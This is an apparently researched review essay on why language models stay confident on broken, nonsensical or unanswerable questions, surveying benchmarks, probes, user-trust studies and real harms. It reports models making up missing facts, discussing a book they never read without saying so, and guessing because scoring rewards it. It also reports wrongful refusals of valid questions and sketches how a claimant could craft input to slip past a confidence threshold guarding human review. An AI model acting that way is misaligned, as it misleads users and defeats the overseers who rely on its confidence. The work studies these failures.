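People mostly could not answer the fragments of SQuAD questions on which models stayed confident. Longpre and colleagues had people answer 100 questions in several versions. The answers exactly matched the reference on 82.3% of the original questions, 32.0% of BERT's fragments, 26.0% of XLNet's and 17.0% of random cuts. People did better on the models' fragments than on random cuts, so the fragments keep some information, but far too little to justify the models' confidence.

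The Broncos question can be used to estimate roughly how confident a model should be when it sees only a fragment. "Where did practice Super?" could come from a question about the Broncos, who practised at Stanford, or about the Panthers, who practised elsewhere. If both are equally likely, Stanford should get a probability of about 0.5, but the model gave it 0.84.

A model can also make up for missing text with knowledge from training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by removing the evidence passages from 1,519 yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering benchmark, while leaving the questions intact. Models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned much of the biomedical content. High confidence can be justified in such cases, unless the user wants to know what a particular document states. But this explanation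 applies only when the question is intact, because biomedical knowledge cannot help a model answer a question whose subject has been deleted.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A language model can say it does not know, but it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

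They argue that developers reward this behaviour by tuning their models to do well on tests that score answers only as right or wrong. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

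A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points, a right one still earns 1 and declining still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k,

which is above zero only if p > k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = k / (1 + k) and solve for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because answering would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70% sure should decline, because answering would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, so that a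 model can decide accordingly whether to answer.

The calculation assumes that the model has a reliable estimate of p. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training by maximum likelihood tends to produce one. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training should remove the mismatch. They reproduce results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, and suggest that this stage can disturb calibration.

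The argument for good calibration concerns averages over text like the training data, so it need not contradict the view that maximum likelihood causes overconfidence on nonsense. It implies little about inputs that are rare or absent in such text, and Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate source of errors. They give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models may answer wrongly because few similar questions appear in the training data.

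Kalai and colleagues support the scoring explanation with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train models under different scoring rules, so they have not shown how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. Their argument also concerns why models choose to answer, which doesn't by itself explain their confidence, because a model could guess while assigning its answer a low probability.

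The argument that guessing always beats declining applies less directly to nonsensical questions than to difficult ones, because it assumes that some answer would be marked right. When a question has no right answer, guessing and declining both score 0, so right-or-wrong scoring favors neither. Any pressure to answer must carry over from ordinary questions, where guessing can earn points. If wrong answers lost 3 points, answering a nonsensical question would score −3 and declining would score 0, but this would matter only if the test included such questions.

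## Do current models recognise unanswerable and nonsensical questions?

Current language models can say that a question has no answer, but most don't do so reliably. In 2026 tests, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of nonsensical questions, depending on the model, and no model averaged above 50% on a set of flawed mathematics problems. Models that do well on one of these tests can do badly on the other.

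### The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. They paid crowdworkers to write the questions by hand because questions made in simpler ways, such as by pairing a question with an unrelated paragraph, shared few words with the paragraph and were too easy to spot. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase that looked like a plausible answer.

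One paragraph on wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't contain the answer to "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a careless reader might choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

Nearly half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, so a program that always declined to answer would have an F1 of 48.9. The best model at release scored 66.3, while people scored 89.5. The same model scored about 86 on SQuAD 1.1.

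BERT scored 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0 later that year, and by the end of 2019 the top leaderboard systems had passed the human score. But those systems had trained on tens of thousands of questions of the same kind. When Welbl and colleagues swapped names in the questions, a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 often gave the same answer with higher confidence. It had evidently learned to spot unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers better than unanswerable questions in general.

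### Twenty datasets of questions to decline

Users of a chatbot can ask questions that are unanswerable for many reasons besides a gap in a paragraph. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, started from 82 datasets related to abstention and built a benchmark of 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 is one of the 20. They sorted the questions into six overlapping kinds:

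- Answer unknown: there is no agreed answer, and more detail would not help.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on the person's views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the material supplied lacks a detail that the answer needs.
- Underspecified intent: the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

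The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU. For the problem about Janet's ducks, this would leave a question about how much she earns each day at the market, with no mention of eggs or prices.

A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, points out the flaw in the question, or answers only the part that has an answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

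The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Even Qwen 2.5 32B had persistent trouble with questions that had false premises, missing details or subjective answers. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on recall.

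On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change, the models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less often when the answer had changed since their training.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Because each pair has the same architecture and pre-training, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training fairly well. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even on the mathematics and science sets, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The model often made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

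The 24% average rests on only two pairs of open-weight models, but a different comparison found a change in the same direction. The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of the model from each stage of its training. Recall rose on most kinds of question during the early stages, when the model learned to follow instructions and match people's preferences. It fell during the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check. The exception was underspecified context, where recall had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

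Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for definite, checkable answers teaches them to give definite answers to everything. This would be a new form of the problem with SQuAD 1.1, whose training questions always had an answer. Scoring that gives no credit for declining to answer, which Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing, would also encourage this.

Some of the invented information may come from memory, because a model may recognise a published GSM8K problem from its last sentence. The benchmark does not distinguish this from a failure to notice the missing information.

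### Do reasoning models notice the flaw and answer anyway?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning text often expressed uncertainty even when the final answer did not. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this mismatch in five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM, a set made by altering competition mathematics problems, for example by deleting key information or adding impossible conditions. They prompted the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

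The models failed either by making up missing information or by never finishing. In a problem about buying an appliance from a television advertisement, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, and answered 6. When a problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, a model kept returning to the same point, at times writing that the information was insufficient, until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

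Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it correctly said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. Many of the models could also explain the flaw when asked why the question was unanswerable, but this is weak evidence that they had recognised it, because the request reveals that there is a flaw.

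A linear probe gives better evidence. This simple classifier uses the model's internal activity at each token to predict whether the problem is answerable. The researchers trained one on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and averaged its predictions over the reasoning so far. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it exceeded 80% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.

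So the information was present in the model, but "err knowingly" is a stronger claim. A probe can pick up any pattern that separates the two groups, including traces of how the problems were altered, whether or not the model uses that pattern to choose its answer. The interruptions suggest that the model can use the information at least sometimes. Liu and colleagues found that the average token probability of the reply "I don't know" at the interruptions was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

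Their remedy, which doesn't retrain the model, runs the probe while the model reasons. When the probe indicates that the problem is unanswerable, the method intervenes to encourage the model to abstain. The table gives results on SUM, in percent.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before | After | Correct on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
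| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5. The gains were smaller on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems, where the Qwen3 models already abstained at least 80% of the time. Because the researchers trained the probe on SUM problems, the SUM results probably overstate how well the method works. It also needs access to a model's internal activity, so only the developer could apply it to a model hosted on a company's servers.

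### Mathematics problems that experts got wrong

Flaws that a mathematician has overlooked are harder to notice than a deleted sentence, which often leaves a problem looking incomplete. For *Soohak* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues paid mathematicians and students to write new benchmark problems. They rejected some submissions because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer, and kept 99 of these to test whether models notice the flaws. A model gets a point only if it says that the problem is faulty as written. A specific answer scores nothing, and neither does a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics.

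Each of eleven models tried every problem three times. The table also gives their scores on the 340 hardest valid problems.

| Model | Valid problems, average of three tries (%) | Faulty problems, average of three tries (%) | Faulty problems, right at least once in three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.3 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.7 | 43.1 | 50.5 |
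| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 18.8 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.4 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Models that solved more hard problems did not always notice more faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved three times as many valid problems as GLM-5 but noticed fewer faults. GLM-5 was also inconsistent. It noticed about three quarters of the faults at least once across repeated tries, but only half on an average try, which is the rate a user who asks once can expect.

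Models fail some problems on this test because they don't understand the mathematics. A model that cannot follow a problem about algebraic topology is unlikely to see that the problem lacks an assumption, so a low score does not always mean that a model ignored a fault it could have noticed. Son and colleagues do not report how often models rejected valid problems, so GLM-5's lead may also come partly from a general tendency to call problems faulty.

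### Nonsense in professional language

*BullshitBench v2*, released in 2026 by Peter Gostev (petergpt on GitHub), tests models on 100 nonsensical questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions sound professional and use real vocabulary, but combine terms that do not belong together. They are built with 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible-sounding framework or applying a mechanism where it makes no sense. One legal question relies on the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution, and another asks about an "attributable elasticity". Boards do have fiduciary duties, but "fiduciary intensity" is not a real quantity.

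Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response on a three-point scale:

- Clear pushback (2 points): the response plainly rejects the broken premise.
- Partial challenge (1 point): it points out problems but still works with the premise.
- Accepted nonsense (0 points): it treats the question as valid.

Each response's score is the mean of its three grades. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting and reports that the judges agreed about 80% of the time. The table gives the percentage of questions that got clear pushback.

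| Developer | Model | Clear pushback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (several agents together) | 67 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4 |
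| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2 |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Claude models then improved sharply, while OpenAI and Google models improved much less. By May 2026 Gostev's petergpt repository listed 156 combinations. The newest, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly pushed back on a smaller share of questions than GPT-5.4 did, but the two are different kinds of product, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI's models got worse.

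Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 74% and 79% on BullshitBench, depending on which of Arena's two figures is used, but only 27.6% on *Soohak*'s faulty mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48% and 41.4% respectively. A model needs general knowledge and a willingness to contradict the user to notice that a board resolution has no measurable intensity, and mathematical knowledge to notice that a theorem needs another assumption.

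### Does BullshitBench reward a style of refusing?

The main published objection to the benchmark is Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, which analysed 8,000 responses from an early version of the results. It argues that the benchmark's "detection rate" measures how a model responds to nonsense, not whether the model notices it. A model can notice that a question is nonsense and still try to help, for instance by treating the strange term as a metaphor. The grading instructions give such a response 0, the same score as if the model had noticed nothing. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question about fiduciary intensity, it wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring method on the definition. All three judges gave the response 0.

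The objection is right about the label, but it explains little of the difference between developers. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 responses graded as accepted nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in about 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the share to 25%, but those words were more common in accepted nonsense than in clear pushback, so they are poor evidence of detection. Regrading the 6% as partial challenges would raise OpenAI's average score from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, leaving the gap almost unchanged. The true share may be higher than 6%, because a phrase search can miss recognition that a model put in other words.

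The same analysis examined whether the judges favour their own developers' models. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI models scores 0.26 higher than the other two judges did. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did, so favouritism by that judge does not explain Anthropic's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever used the middle grade. A standard measure of agreement between the judges was 0.664, just below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for tentative conclusions, though it rose to 0.796 when near misses counted as partial agreement.

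Ashita Orbis accepts that there is also a case for the strict grading. If a patient asks about a medical concept that does not exist, and the model mentions in passing that the term is unusual before recommending a treatment plan, the patient may still follow the plan, so it makes little difference that the model noticed. Gostev does not seem to have published a reply, and the repository's main chart was still called "Detection Rate by Model" in May 2026.

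It is less clear why Anthropic's models lead. Arena concludes that the developer's training choices matter, since neither model size nor reasoning accounts for the results. Ashita Orbis points to Anthropic's published aim of correcting users' false premises. Training on Claude's responses evidently does not pass on the habit. Six entries from model families that Anthropic says other companies trained this way averaged 0.646, compared with 0.656 for unrelated models. Nobody has published an experiment that adds or removes the relevant training and measures the change.

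### Does more reasoning help?

Studies disagree on whether more reasoning helps models recognise unanswerable questions, partly because "more reasoning" can mean special training, a longer token limit or a higher effort setting on the same model. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable problems improved, while abstention stayed about the same on GSM8K and got worse on UMWP. Changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

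The mathematics problems in *Soohak* gave similar results. When gpt-oss-120b moved from medium to high effort, the share of valid problems it solved at least once in three tries rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the share of faults it detected fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. Adding a longer limit to high effort raised fault detection to 55.6%. Qwen3-235B also detected more faults with a longer limit, but the increase was from five to only nine of the 99 problems. With so few problems, neither model's change is firm evidence of a trend.

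Arena reports that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting nonsense. The results were more even in Ashita Orbis' analysis, where reasoning lowered the scores of 11 of the 25 models tested at different reasoning levels, raised those of 8 and made no clear difference to 6.

Ashita Orbis attributes much of the harm from reasoning to response length. Reasoning made the responses of Claude models slightly shorter and those of other models longer, and the judges have to decide whether the answer in a response outweighs the pushback. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning said that the "attributable elasticity" was zero and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question magnificent, used several theories to answer it, and got 0.

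The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length explains only about 14% of the variation in score changes. It is also unclear whether added length lowered the scores, because a model that accepts a premise has more to write about. The reply with reasoning praised a meaningless question, so a grade of 0 seems fair however much the model understood.

Ending the reasoning early helped Liu and colleagues' small models. They tried two existing methods, which stop the reasoning once the model's intermediate answers become stable or confident. One of them raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention on SUM from 21.1% to 56.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable problems from 69.7% to 62.7%. Some of the benefit must come from cutting off reasoning that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

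The evidence best supports the view that reasoning doesn't reliably improve how models handle unanswerable questions, and that training them to reach checkable answers can make them handle such questions worse. The Claude results show that a model can reason at length and still reject nonsense.

### How often do models refuse good questions?

All 100 BullshitBench questions are nonsense, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 91% result doesn't measure how often it would reject an unusual but sensible question from a lawyer or an engineer. *Soohak*'s faulty problems have the same limitation, but the benchmark also includes valid problems, on which a model that rejected everything would score zero.

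*AbstentionBench* includes answerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. However, precision depends on the mix of questions. In an invented example, a test has 900 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model abstains on 360 of the first group and 30 of the second. Its precision is 360 / 390, or 92%, even though it abstained on 30% of the answerable questions. With equal numbers of both kinds and the same abstention rates, precision would fall to 57%.

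Wrong refusals do happen in other tests. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, some models claimed not to know an answer after the user mentioned an unrelated job, and Welbl and colleagues' BERT model lost about 5 points on answerable questions after training on altered ones. Liu and colleagues measured both accuracy on answerable problems and abstention on unanswerable ones for the same models. Their method lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points and raised abstention by much more. Both groups of problems come from the same competitions, so a model can't tell them apart by subject or style alone. To check for wrong refusals in the same way, BullshitBench would need sensible questions with equally odd-sounding vocabulary.

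## Why is confidence on short nonsensical inputs a safety concern?

An automated question-answering system needs a rule for when to answer, when to ask the user to repeat the question and when to hand over to a person. A common rule compares the model's confidence with a threshold. The concern about nonsensical inputs is that this rule may fail, and the argument has four steps:

1. People and software use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, ask again or call a human.
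2. This protects them only if confidence falls on inputs that the model cannot handle.
3. Confidence need not fall. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the model was more confident when the question was just "did" than when it was complete.
4. The safeguard may therefore let answers through in the very cases it is meant to stop.

With a threshold of 0.8, a system using that model would have withheld its answer to the full question about Tesla (probability 0.78) but given its answer to "did" (0.91).

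Nonsensical questions are a good test of overconfidence because the model should clearly be unsure. If a model is 91% confident about a hard point of tax law, that confidence may be justified.

### Broken questions in ordinary use

Speech systems often produce broken questions, even though few people would type something like "did" into a search box and expect an answer. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant can place emergency calls, measure blood pressure and remind users to take their medication. When its confidence about what the user wanted fell below a threshold, it gave a fallback response instead of acting. This happened with about 6% to 7% of requests over six months.

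The researchers labelled 3,030 different inputs of this kind. In 71% of them, the user had not meant to address the assistant, and the watch had picked up a radio, a television or a remark to someone else. Others stopped in the middle because the microphone cut off, or contained a misheard word, such as a confusion of *Tassen* (cups) with *Tasten* (buttons). The threshold worked in these cases. If the assistant was confident about a misheard request, it acted on it and the request was left out of the data, so the study does not estimate how often that happened.

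Speech recognition can also make damaged input hard for the answering model to detect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, lists failures such as text invented for clips with no speech and audio that the app never sends. The answering model may then receive a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, or half a question.

One remedy is to ask the speaker again, and *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) tests a system that asks only for the words it missed. This sometimes fails because the system can mishear the reply too. One transcript read in part "the like declares a variable isn't and then yeah because". The system asked for the words before "the like", misheard the reply, and produced a transcript that made no more sense than the first.

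### Exploiting a threshold

When a confidence threshold determines whether a human reviews a case, people have a reason to manipulate the model's confidence. Suppose an insurer automatically pays small claims when a model is at least 90% confident in its reading of the form, and sends the rest to staff. A dishonest claimant would benefit from wording that misleads the model without making it unsure. If they could submit many versions and see which ones went to staff, they could search for such wording without access to the model's parameters, much as AddSent needed only the model's answers.

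The number of accidents depends on how often confidence stays high on the damaged questions people actually send. But an attacker needs only one input that works, so a system that handles nearly all damaged questions correctly could still be easy to exploit.

### How much people rely on confident answers

Unwarranted confidence is a safety concern partly because some people use a model's confidence to decide how much to check its answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. One interviewee said a confidence rating would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took "very confident" to mean the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to.

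In the experiment, each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. The effect was small, and in the survey, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. But correctness had no larger effect on the ratings, since right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times higher than the right one.

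Most chatbot answers come without a confidence rating, so readers judge how confident an answer is from its wording. According to the research review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people interpret statements without hedging as confident. People who rate answers to help train models also often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct.

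The effect is much larger when people who have an AI answer are compared with people who have none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised people's average confidence from 30% to 76%. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17%, but people without AI reached 33% under the same terms.

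These experiments show that a wrong answer can lead people to drop doubts they would otherwise have acted on. But the researchers picked questions that the model would fail, so the figures do not measure the usual effect of AI advice, which is often right. The experiments also did not vary how confident the advice sounded. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the Wharton School reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026).

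*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* adds that 477 people used the fake health assistant, whose false claims included one that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Offering a button to verify a claim had almost no effect by itself. People who used the button trusted the chatbot much less, but only half of participants used it when free to choose.

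Companies can't count on users to complain when an answer is wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 63% were labelled as containing some kind of failure. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One common type, which they call the confidence trap, is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. Many of the conversations had only one user message, which gave the user little chance to object, but even in longer ones about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the opening messages to newer models, which failed much less often, but most of their failures would still have been invisible.

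### Do chatbots recognise their own failures?

If a model could detect afterwards that it had done badly, a system could still withdraw the answer or call in a person. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reports a test of this by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. People and four chatbots (versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) estimated their performance before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions, predicting football results and identifying sketches.

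People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident before the task. Afterwards, people moved their estimates closer to their real scores, while the chatbots became, if anything, more overconfident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had got 14.4 right.

The results varied with the model and the task. Sonnet was less overconfident than the other models, and ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. In an early version of the study, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2024), Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie found that ChatGPT's average confidence in its football predictions matched its accuracy. The tasks were meaningful, so they test whether models recognise failure in general, not whether they recognise nonsense.

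Other tests suggest that the problem is not limited to those chatbots. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), language models overestimated their own accuracy far more than people of similar accuracy, who overestimated theirs by only 4 percentage points. The models also became more overconfident as their certainty fell, and a damaged question should make a model very uncertain.

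*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested how confident models are in each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how confidence was measured. When each was presented as the user's answer, it was between 135% and 243%. This is a concern for software that asks a model to check its own work instead of calling a person.

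A question can also be clear but impossible for a model to answer. An informal test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, used *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The publisher printed only 2,000 copies, and no digital version seems to exist. The tester, who had read the book closely, asked the model what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

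At every reasoning setting, the model discussed the description as if it had read it. At the highest setting, it called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and explained why he might have exaggerated. The tester judged nearly all of its claims about the description wrong. Asking for epistemic humility mostly made the wording more tentative, and the model then disclosed that it had no access to the book at only one setting.

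The tester asked one model one question and kept the details of the errors private in order to reuse the question, so others cannot check the judgement without the book. But the replies show that the model never mentioned that it had not read the text. A reader without the book would have had no reason to doubt the answers.

### Harms and near misses

The largest record of harm from confident wrong answers comes from the courts. The lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. The rise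 does not show that the tools got worse, because lawyers' growing use of AI and judges' closer attention to citations probably contributed to it.

Giving a model real documents to work from has not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools still produced invented or incorrect material at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents.

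In April 2025, users found that Google's AI-written summaries would explain sayings they had just made up. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes the explanations as fabricated but very confident. In an example from Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the summary explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. A person asked to guess might say the same, but the summary was wrong to present its guess as the meaning of an established saying.

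Three hikers who planned a climb of Mount Shasta in California with Google's Gemini spent a night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports the county sheriff's claim that Gemini advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. They had also reached the summit at 7 pm and tried to descend in the dark, and it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

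The medical evidence above comes from experiments with invented advice, which harmed no patients. The court cases and the hikers' rescue did not start with nonsensical questions. They support the claim that people act on confident answers without checking them, but not the claim that damaged questions are a common cause of harm.

### Objections

A simple filter could reject gibberish before the model's confidence matters. Schneider and colleagues built several filters to separate accidental speech from real requests, and small classifiers did better than the three language models they tried. One of the best classifiers was right 91% of the time and took a small fraction of a second. It discarded 10% of real requests and, judging from its reported precision and recall, let through about 9% of accidental speech.

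A filter of this kind would easily stop "did", but it would be much less effective against questions with one word missing or changed. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" looks like a typo, and a request about buttons from someone who said "cups" may contain nothing odd. An attacker would also look for wording that passes the filter.

Laboratory fragments may be rare in real use, and experiments that search for failures don't measure how often they normally occur, but a rare failure can still happen often in a large system. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a problem affecting one message in a million would have occurred 2,600 times a day. Damaged input is also fairly common in speech, as the smartwatch data show, and someone can create it on purpose even where it is otherwise rare.

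Another objection is that a confidence threshold only requires the model to rank questions correctly. If a model is less confident on every bad question than on every good one, an operator can set the threshold between the two groups, even if the model is overconfident on all of them. Similarly, ratings that add up to 198% could still put the four options in the right order.

However, ranking by confidence can be wrong. The model was more confident on "Did" than on the full question, and Longpre and colleagues found the same reversal for BERT in 85% of SQuAD cases. The deletion procedure favours such fragments, so these results don't show how models rank questions damaged by accident. A model can also be well calibrated on average and still rank its answers poorly. In the 2024 football study, ChatGPT's average confidence matched its accuracy, but its confidence was a poor guide to which predictions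 were right. People's confidence was no better, probably because football results are hard to predict.

The most recent evidence against this concern is that newer models often challenge nonsense, and the best of them clearly rejected 91% of the questions in BullshitBench. For a person reading the reply, a written objection is a better safeguard than a probability. But some models hardly ever object, and the benchmark's questions are complete sentences, so the results may not carry over to fragments. Software may also miss the objection, because the model may have nowhere to put it if the program reads only a probability or requires the model to fill in a field marked "answer".

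### When nobody reads the answer

A person who asks a question knows what they meant and may notice if the reply is about something else. But a program that acts on a model's answer usually has only the words it received, so it can't distinguish a cut-off question from a complete one.

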